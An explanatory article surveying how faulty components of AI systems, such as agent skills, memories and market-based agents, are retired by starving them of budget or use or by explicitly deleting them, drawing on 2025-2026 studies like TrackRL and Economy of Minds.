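# Retiring faulty AI components: cutting off their resources or deleting them

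## What it means to starve or delete a component

Most AI systems in use today consist of more than a single model. A language model works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory, sub-agents and the loop it runs in. The system also gathers parts as it runs, such as written procedures, stored memories, cached answers and helper agents. Some of these parts are faulty from the start, and others become faulty when something around them changes. Operators can starve a faulty part, letting it lose compute, budget or use until it drops out, or they can identify it and delete it. Most of the direct evidence on this choice dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from agent memories and skill libraries. The evidence for caches, sub-networks and model weights is more indirect.

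A coding agent might have a stored procedure for building and packaging a project. Such a procedure, called a skill, is an instruction that the agent retrieves and places in its prompt when it seems relevant to a task. This skill pins a package to a particular version, which is right for months until the project moves to a release that needs a newer version of the package. The builds then fail because the skill's description still matches any request to build the project, so the agent keeps retrieving it.

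The case is invented, but such cases are ordinary. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 real skills and confirmed that 22 contained at least one outdated assumption about packages, web addresses or settings. Its monitor flagged skills including one for speeding up builds and one for Python packaging. Some of these outdated assumptions break nothing (one flagged problem was a documentation page that had moved), but when one does matter, there may be no warning. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem silent staleness. After a software release, the old skill still loads and the agent can still find it, but its guidance describes the previous version.

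The operators can starve the build skill without anyone opening it. The scaffold might count the rounds since the agent last picked the skill and drop it at some limit. Or it might give the skill a budget, deduct from it for every failed build, and stop offering the skill when the budget runs out. If a broken build skill matches every build request, the first rule won't remove it, because each new pick resets the counter to zero, but the budget rule will after enough failed builds.

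A maintainer diagnoses the fault before deleting the skill. They read the log of a failed build, trace the error to the pinned version, and check that the build passes without the skill. Then they remove only that skill. The next build works if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has lost a good procedure and the builds still fail.

Another option is repair, which here would mean changing one version number. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature on agent skills, ends its account of a skill's life with the skill being revised, replaced or retired. Repair often makes more sense than removal when only a line or two is faulty.

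### Terms

A component is any separable part of an AI system that the system can stop using, such as an agent, a skill, a memory record, a cached answer, an expert sub-network or a set of weights. Retiring a component means ending its influence on the system by any method.

Starving a component means retiring it through a standing rule that cuts its compute, budget, selection or training signal until it has no influence. A rule with a disuse trigger acts when the system has not selected the component for some time. A rule with a loss trigger acts when the component's accumulated results have used up its budget or weight. Explicit deletion means deciding to retire one identified component and then removing it. Loss triggers and most deletions depend on an evaluator, which is the person, test, reward signal or other model that judges a component's results.

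### Trigger, end state and reversal

Retirement methods differ in what triggers them, what state they leave the component in, and whether anyone can reverse them.

One rule can have more than one trigger. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a library that prunes a skill if too many of its runs fail, as a share of the total, or if it has gone too long without a run. The failure test applies only after a minimum number of runs, so that a few unlucky ones do not remove a new skill. Both limits loosen with age, up to a fixed ceiling, which gives older skills some protection. This is a small, deliberate amount of entrenchment, the delay in retiring a component that comes from the wealth, weight or dependants it gathered earlier.

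A component can end up ignored, archived or erased. The skill marketplace in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) ignores skills to different degrees. A skill with low-reliability warnings ranks lower in the search results, while one with a confirmed failure disappears from them until it passes a new check. *Selm* (2026) archives skills with low utility scores by moving them from the active library to a "graveyard".

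Whether a component was archived or erased does not determine whether it can come back. *Selm* archives components in a graveyard, but its rules bar any name there from returning to the active library. A maintainer who erases a skill file from a project under version control, however, can usually restore it with one command.

Careless naming hides these distinctions. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, test a mechanism that they call "deletion", which removes a skill from the library once the agent has gone five consecutive rounds without selecting it. The name describes how the process ends, but disuse triggers the removal and nobody judges the skill, so this is starvation by the definitions above. It is not unusual for starvation to end in erasure. For example, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, run a market of language-model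 agents and delete any agent whose wealth falls below zero.

Whether a component gets erased is a poor test of which method is in use. The methods differ mainly in who or what decides, and on what evidence. A disuse trigger is based on a record of selections, which depend on the selector as well as on the skill. Tam and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b picked between 6.4 and 7.1 skills per attempt, while gpt-6-sol picked about half a skill, so a limit of five idle rounds is much harsher for gpt-6-sol's library. A loss trigger is based on results, which are closer to what an operator cares about but usually belong to a whole run in which many components took part. Explicit deletion requires a finding about the individual component.

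A program can determine that a component does harm. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that estimates each skill's utility partly from runs that used no skill, and permanently removes a skill once even the upper confidence bound on its utility is below zero. New skills are exempt until there is enough evidence. This rule is similar to a loss trigger, but it counts as deletion because it tests whether the skill itself does harm, while a failure count only measures how things went when the skill was in use.

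*Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that when an agent scores the same with and without a skill, the scores do not show whether the model has absorbed what the skill teaches or still lacks the ability. The paper proposes retiring a skill based on evidence of what the model can do unaided.

The table places six examples on the three points. The expert in the fourth row is one of many sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them.

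| Example | Trigger | End state | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt agent in a market | Losses | Erased | Only from a saved copy |
| Unused skill | Disuse | Erased from the live library | From a backup, or if the agent writes the lesson down again |
| Expired cache entry | Age, or disuse in caches that evict the least recently used entry | Erased | Yes, by computing the answer again |
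| Expert that receives no tokens | Disuse | Ignored; its weights stay in the model | Yes, if the router starts choosing it again |
| Unlearned fact | A decision about that fact | Erased, so far as the method works | Yes, from a saved copy of the earlier weights |
| Revoked agent | A decision about that agent | Archived: its code stays, its access ends | Yes, by restoring its access |

The cache entry is the least clear example of starvation. Its time limit is a standing rule, but it removes entries regardless of how much they are used, so neither disuse nor loss triggers the removal. It still counts as starvation because nobody made a decision about that particular entry.

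### Where the ideas come from

The loss trigger is older than language models. In the 1980s John Holland worked on classifier systems, programs made of many simple rules of the form "if the state looks like this, take that action". It was hard to decide how much credit to give a rule that fires early in a long sequence when the reward comes only at the end. Holland published a method for doing this, the bucket brigade, in 1985, and Grefenstette (1988) clearly explains a simplified version in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*.

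Every rule has a strength. Rules that match the current state bid a fixed fraction *b* of their strength, and a random draw weighted by the bids picks one to fire. The winner pays its bid to the rule that fired just before it, and the last rule in the sequence collects the outside reward. If rule *i* fires and rule *j* fires next, the strength of rule *i* changes like this:

new *S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − *bS*ᵢ + *bS*ⱼ

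With *b* at 0.1, a rule of strength 100 whose successor has strength 500 gives up 10, receives 50 and rises to 140. If its successors have no strength, it receives nothing and falls to 90, then 81, and has lost more than half its strength after seven firings. Weak rules win fewer auctions and face competition from new rules, which the system breeds from strong ones. A rule that never fires loses nothing, so it keeps its strength forever unless the designer adds a tax. Because loss triggers only catch rules that are used, many designs combine them with disuse triggers.

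Charging rent is one way to combine starving and deleting a component. *Incentive Engineering*, an early proposal for managing computer storage, describes landlords who own the space and charge data objects rent at rates set by auction. An object earns fees from the other objects that refer to it. An object that nothing refers to earns no such fees but still owes rent, so it loses money.

Eric Baum extended the market idea in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), proposing the Hayek machine, a program that learns by gradually adding useful agents to a market and eliminating poor ones. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes in full a later version, in which the winner of each auction temporarily owns the whole problem. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and then collects any reward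 and the next winner's bid. The system removes an agent if and only if its wealth falls below its initial capital, and returns any remaining money to the agent that created it.

Baum and Durdanovic also suggest why Holland's classifier systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems. Many rules are active at once and they usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active at the right moment even if its action does damage. This is a serious objection to relying on starvation, because bankruptcy removes harmful components only if the harm they do reduces their balances. Baum and Durdanovic's remedy was strict ownership and a rule that payments between agents neither create nor destroy money. Their experiments suggest that such details matter a great deal. The full system learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks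 high. When they instead chose auction winners at random, with probability proportional to their bids, as some classifier systems do, it never got beyond six blocks.

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI research agents, makes a similar division in agent memory, between passive and active forgetting. Passive forgetting follows automatic, mostly time-based rules. MemoryBank, a system the survey cites, lets memories fade along a curve taken from human psychology unless something reinforces them. Active forgetting targets particular content, often because it contradicts something newer. Examples include an explicit delete command in the memory system Mem0 and unlearning, which alters a model's weights to remove specific knowledge. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats discarding low-utility entries as one part of memory "evolution",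 along with merging duplicates and resolving conflicts.

Passive and active forgetting correspond roughly to starvation and explicit deletion. The distinction concerns what triggers forgetting and doesn't specify what happens to the forgotten material. In passive forgetting, MemGPT moves its oldest messages into long-term storage, while MEM1 discards all earlier context after every step. In active forgetting, Zep marks an outdated entry as invalid but keeps it. The loss trigger, which comes from the market systems, has no obvious place in this division because it is automatic like passive forgetting but responds to results.

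### Four measures for comparing methods

Time to correction is the time from when a component becomes faulty to when it stops influencing the system. For explicit deletion, it includes the time taken to notice the fault, find the component responsible and remove it. For starvation, it depends on the rule's limits and on how often the component comes up. Deleting a file does not end this period if copies of its content are still in use.

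The harm a faulty component does while it remains in use is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a use goes wrong and by the damage when one does. A skill that breaks a test build fifty times may do less damage than one that corrupts a customer's data once.

Another measure is how many good components are lost. Losing them can hurt performance. On ten tasks, Duan and colleagues found that skills raised a model's average score from 5.88 to 8.68 out of 10. Giving the model the source code worked about as well but used roughly five times as many tokens. In their main experiment, they gave six models, since superseded, a set of skills and a software update, and asked them to remove or revise whatever the update had made obsolete. The results show a tradeoff between fixing stale lines and leaving good ones alone. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the stale lines, but on average only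 55.7% of the lines it changed were on the list of stale ones. MiniMax-M2.5 raised that average to 74.9% but changed only 22.6% of the stale lines. The list includes only lines that the update directly contradicts, so some of the other changed lines may not have been good, and these figures probably overstate the loss somewhat.

Recurrence is the return of a fault after its removal. An agent may relearn a bad lesson from the same misleading experience, or memories, caches or successors may keep reproducing the fault, which is called lock-in. One defence is an exclusion list, a record of removed components that the system checks before it admits new ones. The graveyard in *Selm* works this way, but it compares only names. The same bad instructions under a new name would get past it, leaving only the test that every candidate update has to pass to stop them.

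## Establishing which component is at fault

Each of these measures requires knowing which component is faulty. The fault in the outdated build skill was easy to trace because the log of the failed build led straight to the pinned version. Other faults look like ordinary mistakes by the model. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With a certain skill loaded, the agent divided but did not multiply by 100. They attributed the error to the skill only because the agent scaled the result correctly when it ran the same task without that skill.

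Of the 125 failed tasks that Dong and colleagues traced to a skill, 82 involved a relevant skill that led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. Only 2 involved a skill that did not apply to the task, so searching the library for skills that look out of place would not have helped much.

### Why blame is hard to assign

If a system credits the result of a run to every skill in the prompt, a useless skill gets credit for what the other skills contributed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*. A skill had been added to an agent's library because the overall score rose by 0.006. They then removed one skill at a time and reran the same 314 questions. The new skill contributed −0.005, while an older one called "insert" contributed +0.084. This test measures a skill's contribution only to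 within about 0.04, so the new skill may have been slightly useful after all. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take roughly 5,000 questions.

Hard tasks also make good skills look bad. If a skill raises the success rate on some very hard jobs from 20% to 40%, those jobs still fail more often than they succeed, so a rule that counts failures will remove the skill. A useless skill will look excellent if the agent retrieves it only for easy jobs. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that on the EnterpriseOps-Gym benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 skipped its skills in 4% to 7% of attempts and passed only 16% to 18% of those. The low pass rate may mean that it needed the skills, or that it skipped them on tasks it would have failed anyway.

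Both problems arise because the system normally runs a job once, with the skill, so nobody can compare the result with what would have happened without it.

### Withholding skills at random

TrackRL, the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, makes this comparison while a model trains. Its training method, GRPO, already has the model attempt each task several times (eight in TrackRL) and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. The task and the model are the same throughout a group, so TrackRL can vary the skills and compare the results without running extra attempts.

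The library holds task-level skills, which advise on a whole task, and step-level skills, which advise on the next action. TrackRL retrieves up to three task-level skills at the start of an attempt and up to three step-level skills at every turn. In each attempt, each retrieved skill has an even chance of being put in the prompt or withheld. These choices are independent, so over many groups the other skills appear about equally often in attempts with a given skill and attempts without it, and a useless skill doesn't get credit for the others' effects. A hard task lowers the success rate both with and without the skill. Each group also reserves one attempt with no task-level skills and one with no step-level skills.

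Let *n*⁺ be the number of attempts in a group that had the skill and *c*⁺ the number of those that succeeded, and let *n*⁻ and *c*⁻ be the same counts for attempts without it. The group's difference *d* and weight *w* are:

*d* = *c*⁺/*n*⁺ − *c*⁻/*n*⁻

*w* = *n*⁺*n*⁻ / (*n*⁺ + *n*⁻)

If one of four attempts with the skill succeeded and three of four without it did, then *d* = 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5 and *w* = 16/8 = 2. An unevenly split group gets less weight. For example, with seven attempts on one side and one on the other, *w* = 7/8 = 0.875.

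A difference of −0.5 in a group of eight is weak evidence against a skill. If the skill had no effect and every attempt had an even chance of success, a group with four attempts using the skill and four without it would still show a difference of −0.5 or worse about one time in seven. In a library of hundreds of skills, many harmless ones would soon show such a difference by chance.

TrackRL therefore adds up the evidence over many groups. It keeps running totals of the weights (*W*), of *w* × *d* (*S*), of *w* × *d*² (*Q*) and of the number of groups that had attempts on both sides (*G*). At each training step it multiplies the old totals by 0.98 before adding the new results, because the model keeps changing and old comparisons become less relevant. A comparison loses half its influence in about 34 steps. The skill's estimated utility *u* and its standard error are:

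*u* = *S*/*W*

SE(*u*) = √[(*Q* − *S*²/*W*) / (*W*(*G* − 1))]

Suppose a skill has been through ten groups, all split four and four, and ignore the discount. Five groups show a difference of −0.5, three show 0 and two show +0.25. The estimated utility is −0.2, so the skill seems to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the standard error is 0.104. TrackRL uses the upper confidence bound, two standard errors above the estimate. Here that is 0.008, just above zero, so the skill stays. One more group at −0.5 would lower the bound to −0.031, and TrackRL would remove the skill.

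When utility is near zero, TrackRL tells an absorbed skill from one that never worked by a second estimate, mastery, which uses only the attempts where it selected the skill and then withheld it:

*m* = (*c*⁻ + 1) / (*n*⁻ + 2)

SE(*m*) = √[*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n*⁻ + 3)]

Here *c*⁻ and *n*⁻ are running totals over all groups, with the same discount. The extra 1 and 2 start the estimate at 0.5 and stop a few lucky attempts from pushing it to 1. After only the group above, with three successes in four attempts without advice, mastery would be 0.67 with a standard error of 0.18. TrackRL estimates mastery only for task-level skills, because when an attempt succeeds without advice on a single step, it may just mean that the step did not matter.

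### When a skill leaves the library

No skill can leave until it has been through ten comparisons. After that, it can leave in three ways:

| Exit | Condition | Can the skill come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | *u* + 2 SE(*u*) is below zero | No, and its record also blocks close copies |
| Absorbed (task-level skills only) | *u* is zero or less, and *m* − 2 SE(*m*) is at least 0.5 and at least the success rate without task-level skills on that type of task | Yes, if later failures lead the system to write it again |
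| Evicted for space | The pool holds more than 300 skills and *u* is zero or less; the lowest *u* goes first | Yes, in the same way |

The paper uses "retirement" only for absorbed skills. TrackRL lets a pool grow past the limit of 300 if every skill in it is either untested or apparently useful.

Eviction requires much weaker evidence than removal for harm, since an estimate of exactly zero is enough. In training runs on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, most exits were evictions and removals for harm were rare. The run that started from an untrained base model retired 14 skills as absorbed and deleted 497, mostly for space. A run that started from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations never reached the space limit, and it retired 33 skills and deleted 9 as harmful or duplicated.

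Two ablations, which are versions of the system with a part switched off, show what the tracking and the exits are worth. On the set of ALFWorld tasks with familiar room layouts, the success rates were:

| Version | With skills | Without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| No per-skill tracking | 61.7% | close to plain GRPO |
| No exits | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Plain GRPO, no library | – | 58.6% |

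The version without per-skill tracking gives or withholds all the retrieved skills together, so it measures only their combined effect. Its 16-point drop is good evidence for testing skills individually. The evidence for removing skills from the library is mixed. Each figure comes from 128 games and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the fall from 78.1% to 71.9% could be chance, but the fall from 72.7% to 53.1% is too large for that. A model that trains with a library that never shrinks may come to depend on it, and this one did worse without its library than a model that had never had one. But this ablation disables every kind of removal at once, and few skills were removed for being harmful, so we can't tell from it whether removing harmful skills made the difference.

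Waiting for evidence also leaves harmful skills in use. The ten-comparison minimum protects bad new skills as well as good ones, and according to the paper, a system outside simulated benchmarks would need additional checks that do not wait for statistics. TrackRL limits the damage by picking a skill with bad early results less often, even before it has grounds to delete it. When it chooses among relevant skills, it gives most of the weight to estimated utility and adds a bonus for skills it has rarely tried. Picking a suspect skill less often also slows the collection of evidence against it.

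### Testing skills outside training

A deployed agent usually does each job once, so there are no repeated attempts to split into groups. Operators can instead run the experiment separately on a set of test tasks. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew 12 random subsets of a skill library, with each skill having a 40% chance of being included in each subset, and ran 15 tasks with every subset. This tests about a hundred skills at once in 180 runs per model, but the results are noisy. Each combination of skill and task gets only about five runs with the skill and seven without, so the standard deviation of the difference can be as high as 0.29.

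Dong and colleagues instead compared individual runs, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. They blamed a skill when a run with it failed and a matched run, with no skill or a similar one, passed. This is a reasonable way to find skills that may be at fault, but it is weak evidence that they are. In 70 cases, the agent failed with a skill and passed without one. Only 38 remained after they removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the test was probably wrong.

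A test that withholds a skill to see whether it is at fault must remove the skill's name and description as well as its full text. In many scaffolds the names and descriptions stay in the prompt, and the agent chooses when to open the full text. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, found that descriptions alone can change an answer. Asked for the moving average of a customs-duty rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with no skills installed. With any of three skill libraries installed, it gave the same wrong figure, although it never opened a skill. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs". Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 failures that skills introduced on their document questions to this effect. A test that hides only the text of retrieved skills would miss these failures. TrackRL avoids the problem because the skills it withholds do not appear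 in the prompt at all.

Random withholding can't correct for a faulty evaluator. On spreadsheet tasks, Tank and Nama found 32 apparent failures where the agent's formula was fine but the grading software could not calculate it. If a skill teaches a function that the grader does not support, even a perfectly run experiment will make the skill look harmful. Evaluator errors matter at least as much when deleting agent memories, where another model is often the judge.

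### Absorbed or never useful

*Beyond Gain* cites an evaluation of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 produced no gain, measured as the agent's score with the skill minus its score without it. For 24 of these, the agent passed every test with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tests, at the same rate with or without the skill. Gain doesn't distinguish these two groups, but in the second the agent still has a problem that neither the model nor the skill solves.

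*Beyond Gain* measured how often this confusion leads to mistakes. For each skill, a language model wrote a task that stated the goal but left out the knowledge in the skill. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then attempted each task three times with the skill and three times without it. Of 844 skills, 82 had perfect scores both with and without the skill, and 18 scored zero in both cases. A rule that retires any skill whose gain is within 0.10 of zero treats all 100 alike. This rule, a simplified version of one that Wang and colleagues use, removed 57.5% of the skills that scored below 0.4 in both cases. Running the same task more times does not fix this, because it brings both scores closer to their true values, and if those values are equal, the gain moves closer to zero.

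*Beyond Gain* proposes retiring a skill only when the model scores at least 0.8 without it. When the decision is checked on the same task, this rule can't retire a skill that the model fails without, so it is fairer to decide on one task and check on another. In that test, the gain rule wrongly removed 45% of the skills that the model failed both with and without, compared with 14% for the unaided-score rule. Those percentages rest on only 29 decisions, but the gap is probably real. TrackRL avoids this mistake when it retires absorbed skills because it requires high mastery as well as low utility, but it can still make the mistake when it evicts skills to save space.

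A high unaided score can also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill. *Beyond Gain* therefore accepts a task only if at least one other model does better on it with the skill, and nearly half of the tasks with high unaided scores fail that check. Testing a skill on several tasks is also better than repeating one task. Testing on three tasks with one run each misjudged 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for one task with three runs.

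Mistaking a skill that never worked for one the model has mastered may do little harm in the short term, because deleting a useless skill doesn't affect performance. *Beyond Gain* applied two deletion rules to SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with their own skills, and neither caused a detectable loss, while deleting every skill lowered performance by 19.1 points. The harm comes later, when operators believe the model can do something it still can't, and nobody repairs the skill.

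### How often skills cause failures

Several studies ran the same tasks with and without skills and counted the changes in both directions:

| Comparison | Failed only with skills | Passed only with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tank and Nama: 4,374 runs with skills on office tasks | 7% | 13% |
| *Beyond Gain*: 83 SkillsBench tasks in four set-ups, with automatic retrieval | 4% | 13% |
| *Learning by Doing*: each EnterpriseOps-Gym set-up | 14 to 32 tasks | 73 to 94 tasks |

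Skills helped more often than they hurt in all three, but the harm is substantial. Tank and Nama's data showed 324 new failures and 553 new successes, so the failures cancelled 59% of the gains. In each of the 18 combinations of benchmark, model and skill library they tested, the agent failed at least one task that it could do without skills. Some of these changes are luck, since they ran each task only once per condition. *Learning by Doing* is less affected by luck because it ran three trials and counted a task as passed only if at least two succeeded.

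A skill library can also do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues report that one uncurated library lowered GPT-5.1's score on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, from 52.5% to 49.9%. A skill can also waste time and tokens without causing a failure. Dong and colleagues confirmed 182 cases where the agent passed with and without the skill, but the skill increased both time and token use and more than doubled at least one of them. The most common cause was excessive testing and checking.

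These figures count results, and one bad skill can spoil many tasks, so none of them is the share of skills that are faulty. Dong and colleagues searched for harmful cases and added skills from public sites to find more, so their totals are not rates.

### Faults that depend on the task, the model or other skills

A single verdict on a skill may be misleading, because the same skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Wang and colleagues tested a skill that instructed the agent to check that the names in a note matched its contacts before requesting payments. The skill's average effect was close to zero (−0.03), but it raised the success rate by 50 percentage points on tasks that involved settling shared expenses and lowered it by 67 points on tasks that used only one app. Neither deleting the skill nor keeping it for all tasks would preserve the benefit without the harm.

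Wang and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the 103 skills in that library help on some tasks and hurt on others. This figure is probably too high. They counted a skill if its best and worst effects across 15 tasks were more than 0.40 apart, and with so few runs per task, noise alone could produce a spread that wide. Their better evidence for the pattern is that GPT-5.1 improved when they hid the skills that their data predicted would hurt a given task, and got worse when they hid the ones that looked most helpful. On AppWorld's standard tasks, hiding skills task by task added 7.5 points, while splitting, merging and removing skills across the whole library added 2.0.

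Whether a skill is at fault also depends on the model using it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three scaffolds. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others, sometimes because the agent struggled to carry out the skill's recommended procedure. *Beyond Gain* found a similar pattern for absorbed skills: verdicts conflicted across its four models on 37% of skills, far more than random variation between runs would explain. An operator who upgrades the model should therefore repeat the tests, and a library that serves several models should hide a skill from a model it hurts without deleting it for the rest.

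Sometimes the fault lies in a combination of components. When Zhao and colleagues removed one of the skills that worked alongside "insert", the contribution of "insert" fell from +0.084 to +0.018. If a maintainer had deleted that other skill first, "insert" would have looked almost worthless when tested. Skills can also interfere with each other. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied small skills trained into a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about written skills. Of 72 skills, 70 would have passed a test on their own, but every pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. The paper suggests testing pairs in the order in which the agent will use them. If a pair fails, it suggests using the two skills in separate calls so that both can be kept.

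## Letting agents run out of budget

Testing components one at a time and then in pairs takes many runs. A loss trigger needs no separate tests because it acts on the results of ordinary work. The fullest current example is Economy of Minds, a market of language-model agents that Qi and colleagues published in June 2026. It applies the ideas of Holland and Baum to agents that can search company filings, solve maths problems and edit code.

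### How the market works

Every agent in Economy of Minds has a trigger, a policy, a fixed bid and a balance, which the paper calls wealth. The trigger is a prompt that asks a language model whether the agent should act in the current situation. The policy is a second prompt that tells the model what to do. All the agents share one model, whose weights never change.

At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose triggers fire gets to act. As in Holland's bucket brigade, it pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and it collects any reward from the task. The first agent to act pays "the house", so that money leaves the market. Every agent also pays rent at regular intervals, which slowly uses up the money of those that never act.

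The system deletes agents with negative wealth (the paper's pseudocode also removes those at exactly zero) and adds new ones. Some of these are slightly altered copies of the richest agent. Others are amended versions of bankrupt agents, so a fault may survive in a successor.

Suppose a planner, an executor and an answerer each start with 10 units and bid 1, 3 and 5. The planner acts first and pays 1 to the house. The executor pays 3 to the planner and carries out the plan. The answerer pays 5 to the executor and submits the answer, which earns 8 if right and nothing if wrong. Each agent then pays 1 in rent.

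| Agent | Start | Pays, with rent | Receives | Balance after a right answer | Balance after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Executor | 10 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Answerer | 10 | 6 | 8 or 0 | 12 | 4 |

When an answer is wrong, only the answerer loses budget, whichever agent made the mistake. A planner whose bad plan caused the failure still makes a profit. If the next task also fails, the answerer pays another 5, its balance falls to −1, and the system deletes it.

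When an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system resets the other agents' balances to their pre-task levels and reruns the task without the bankrupt agent. The planner and the executor go back to 11. Suppose the only other answerer bids 2. The executor now pays 3 and receives 2, so it starts to lose money, while the planner still receives its 3. The loss moves back along the chain one agent at a time, and the blameless agents go bankrupt first. The planner loses money sooner only if the executor's trigger does not fire on bad plans, so the method depends heavily on how well the triggers separate good work from bad.

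Running a task again is easy in a benchmark, but in a live system the agent may have sent an email or changed a database before running out of budget.

### How newcomers get a turn

If agents bid in proportion to their wealth, as Holland's rules did, rich incumbents can outbid any newcomer. Qi and colleagues tried proportional bids, a single bid for all agents, and bids chosen by the language model. They got the best results from a fourth rule, which sets a newcomer's bid the first time its trigger fires and never changes it. The rule sets the bid slightly above the highest bid among the other agents that could act at that step.

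In the example, a new answerer would enter at about 5.1 and win its first auction. Wealth affects only whether an agent stays, not whether it gets to act. Incumbents' one advantage is that a large balance lets them fail more times before they run out.

The same rule guarantees a faulty newcomer at least one action. It will often get more, because it keeps outbidding the same rivals until it runs out of money or a later newcomer outbids it. A new answerer that starts with 10 units and always fails would drop to 4.9 after one task, before rent, and go bankrupt on the second. Two wrong answers to maths problems do little harm. But if the agent can delete files or move money, a single action may do serious harm, so it should take its first turns in a sandbox.

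### What the experiments show

Qi and colleagues trained the market on 100 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The agents were planners, executors and verifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model chosen for its weakness, and each could write only about 128 tokens at a time. Before training, they solved 15.9% of the test problems together. After training, the best run reached 57.0%, above the 51.9% officially reported for a single agent without these limits, but the mean was 43.9%, eight points below the single agent.

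In any system that selects by score, the best run's figure can reflect luck. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one run, the edits changed the score by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so there was little sign that a typical edit helped. The best version still solved 50% of the tasks. In a simulation where edits had no average effect but the system kept building on high scorers, the median best score was 51%. Such luck can't explain the rise in the mean from 15.9% to 43.9% in Economy of Minds, so the market probably did improve its agents, though it is much less clear that the market beats a single agent.

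The finance experiment used 30 training tasks and 20 test tasks about company filings. Each specialist agent had only one of the four tools. Qi and colleagues also ran the market with parts of it switched off:

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation (altered copies of rich agents) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration (amended versions of bankrupt agents) | 26.0% | 40.0% |
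| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

With 20 test tasks, each task is worth 5 percentage points, so the full market's average lead over the single agent is one or two tasks. The fall to 26.0% without exploration is more convincing but hard to interpret. In the paper, exploration covers both removing bankrupt agents and replacing them, so we can't tell how much the removals contributed. Replacement may well matter more, because if the only agent that can search filings goes bankrupt and isn't replaced, the market can no longer search filings.

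These experiments don't compare bankruptcy with having a person or program identify faulty agents and delete them. The tests also use a frozen population, with no payments, rent or removals, so they measure the agents that training produced rather than a market that retires agents while in service.

The tests have also been small, with societies of 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. The team still plans to compare these societies with a single model that gets the same amount of computing.

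To test whether a powerful agent would take over, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four finance tools to the market of specialists. The generalist multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers attribute this to the generalist's prompt filling up with broad advice, such as to check sources against each other, while the specialists' prompts became more exact about their own tools.

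This is some evidence that early growth doesn't always become permanent. The generalist was not faulty, however. The experiment shows that the market can shrink a group of agents that no longer earns enough to cover its costs, but it doesn't show what would happen to a harmful group that kept earning.

### When useful agents go broke

Agents that do necessary work can also run out of budget. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market at Google DeepMind with a similar chain of payments, except that the agents learn how much to bid. In their simulated translation market, each agent translates from one language to another and pays its own computing costs. Text often has to pass through several languages, and a finished job earns $1.

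With only one agent per translation step, some agents were the only possible buyers of the previous step's work, so they learned to bid almost nothing for it. The agents selling that work then couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. This left other agents without competition, which pushed more prices towards zero until the whole market failed. With two agents per step, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents per step, all of them did.

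This problem partly affects Economy of Minds. Its newcomer rule assigns a bid just above zero to an agent with no rivals, so the agent before it earns almost nothing. An agent's bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence of a fault if it had only one possible buyer.

*Diagon* (2026), a testbed for markets of AI agents, has a rule that can remove good agents in another way. At regular intervals, the market deactivates the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest. The rule removes exactly one agent each time, whether all of them do good work or many are faulty.

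### Outlasting rivals is not the same as doing good work

The agents that survive may not be the ones an operator wants to keep. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with 500 in cash and paid 1 for each unit of stock, 2 a day in overheads and a tax on its cash. A firm left the market permanently if its cash fell below zero. Each shopper compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

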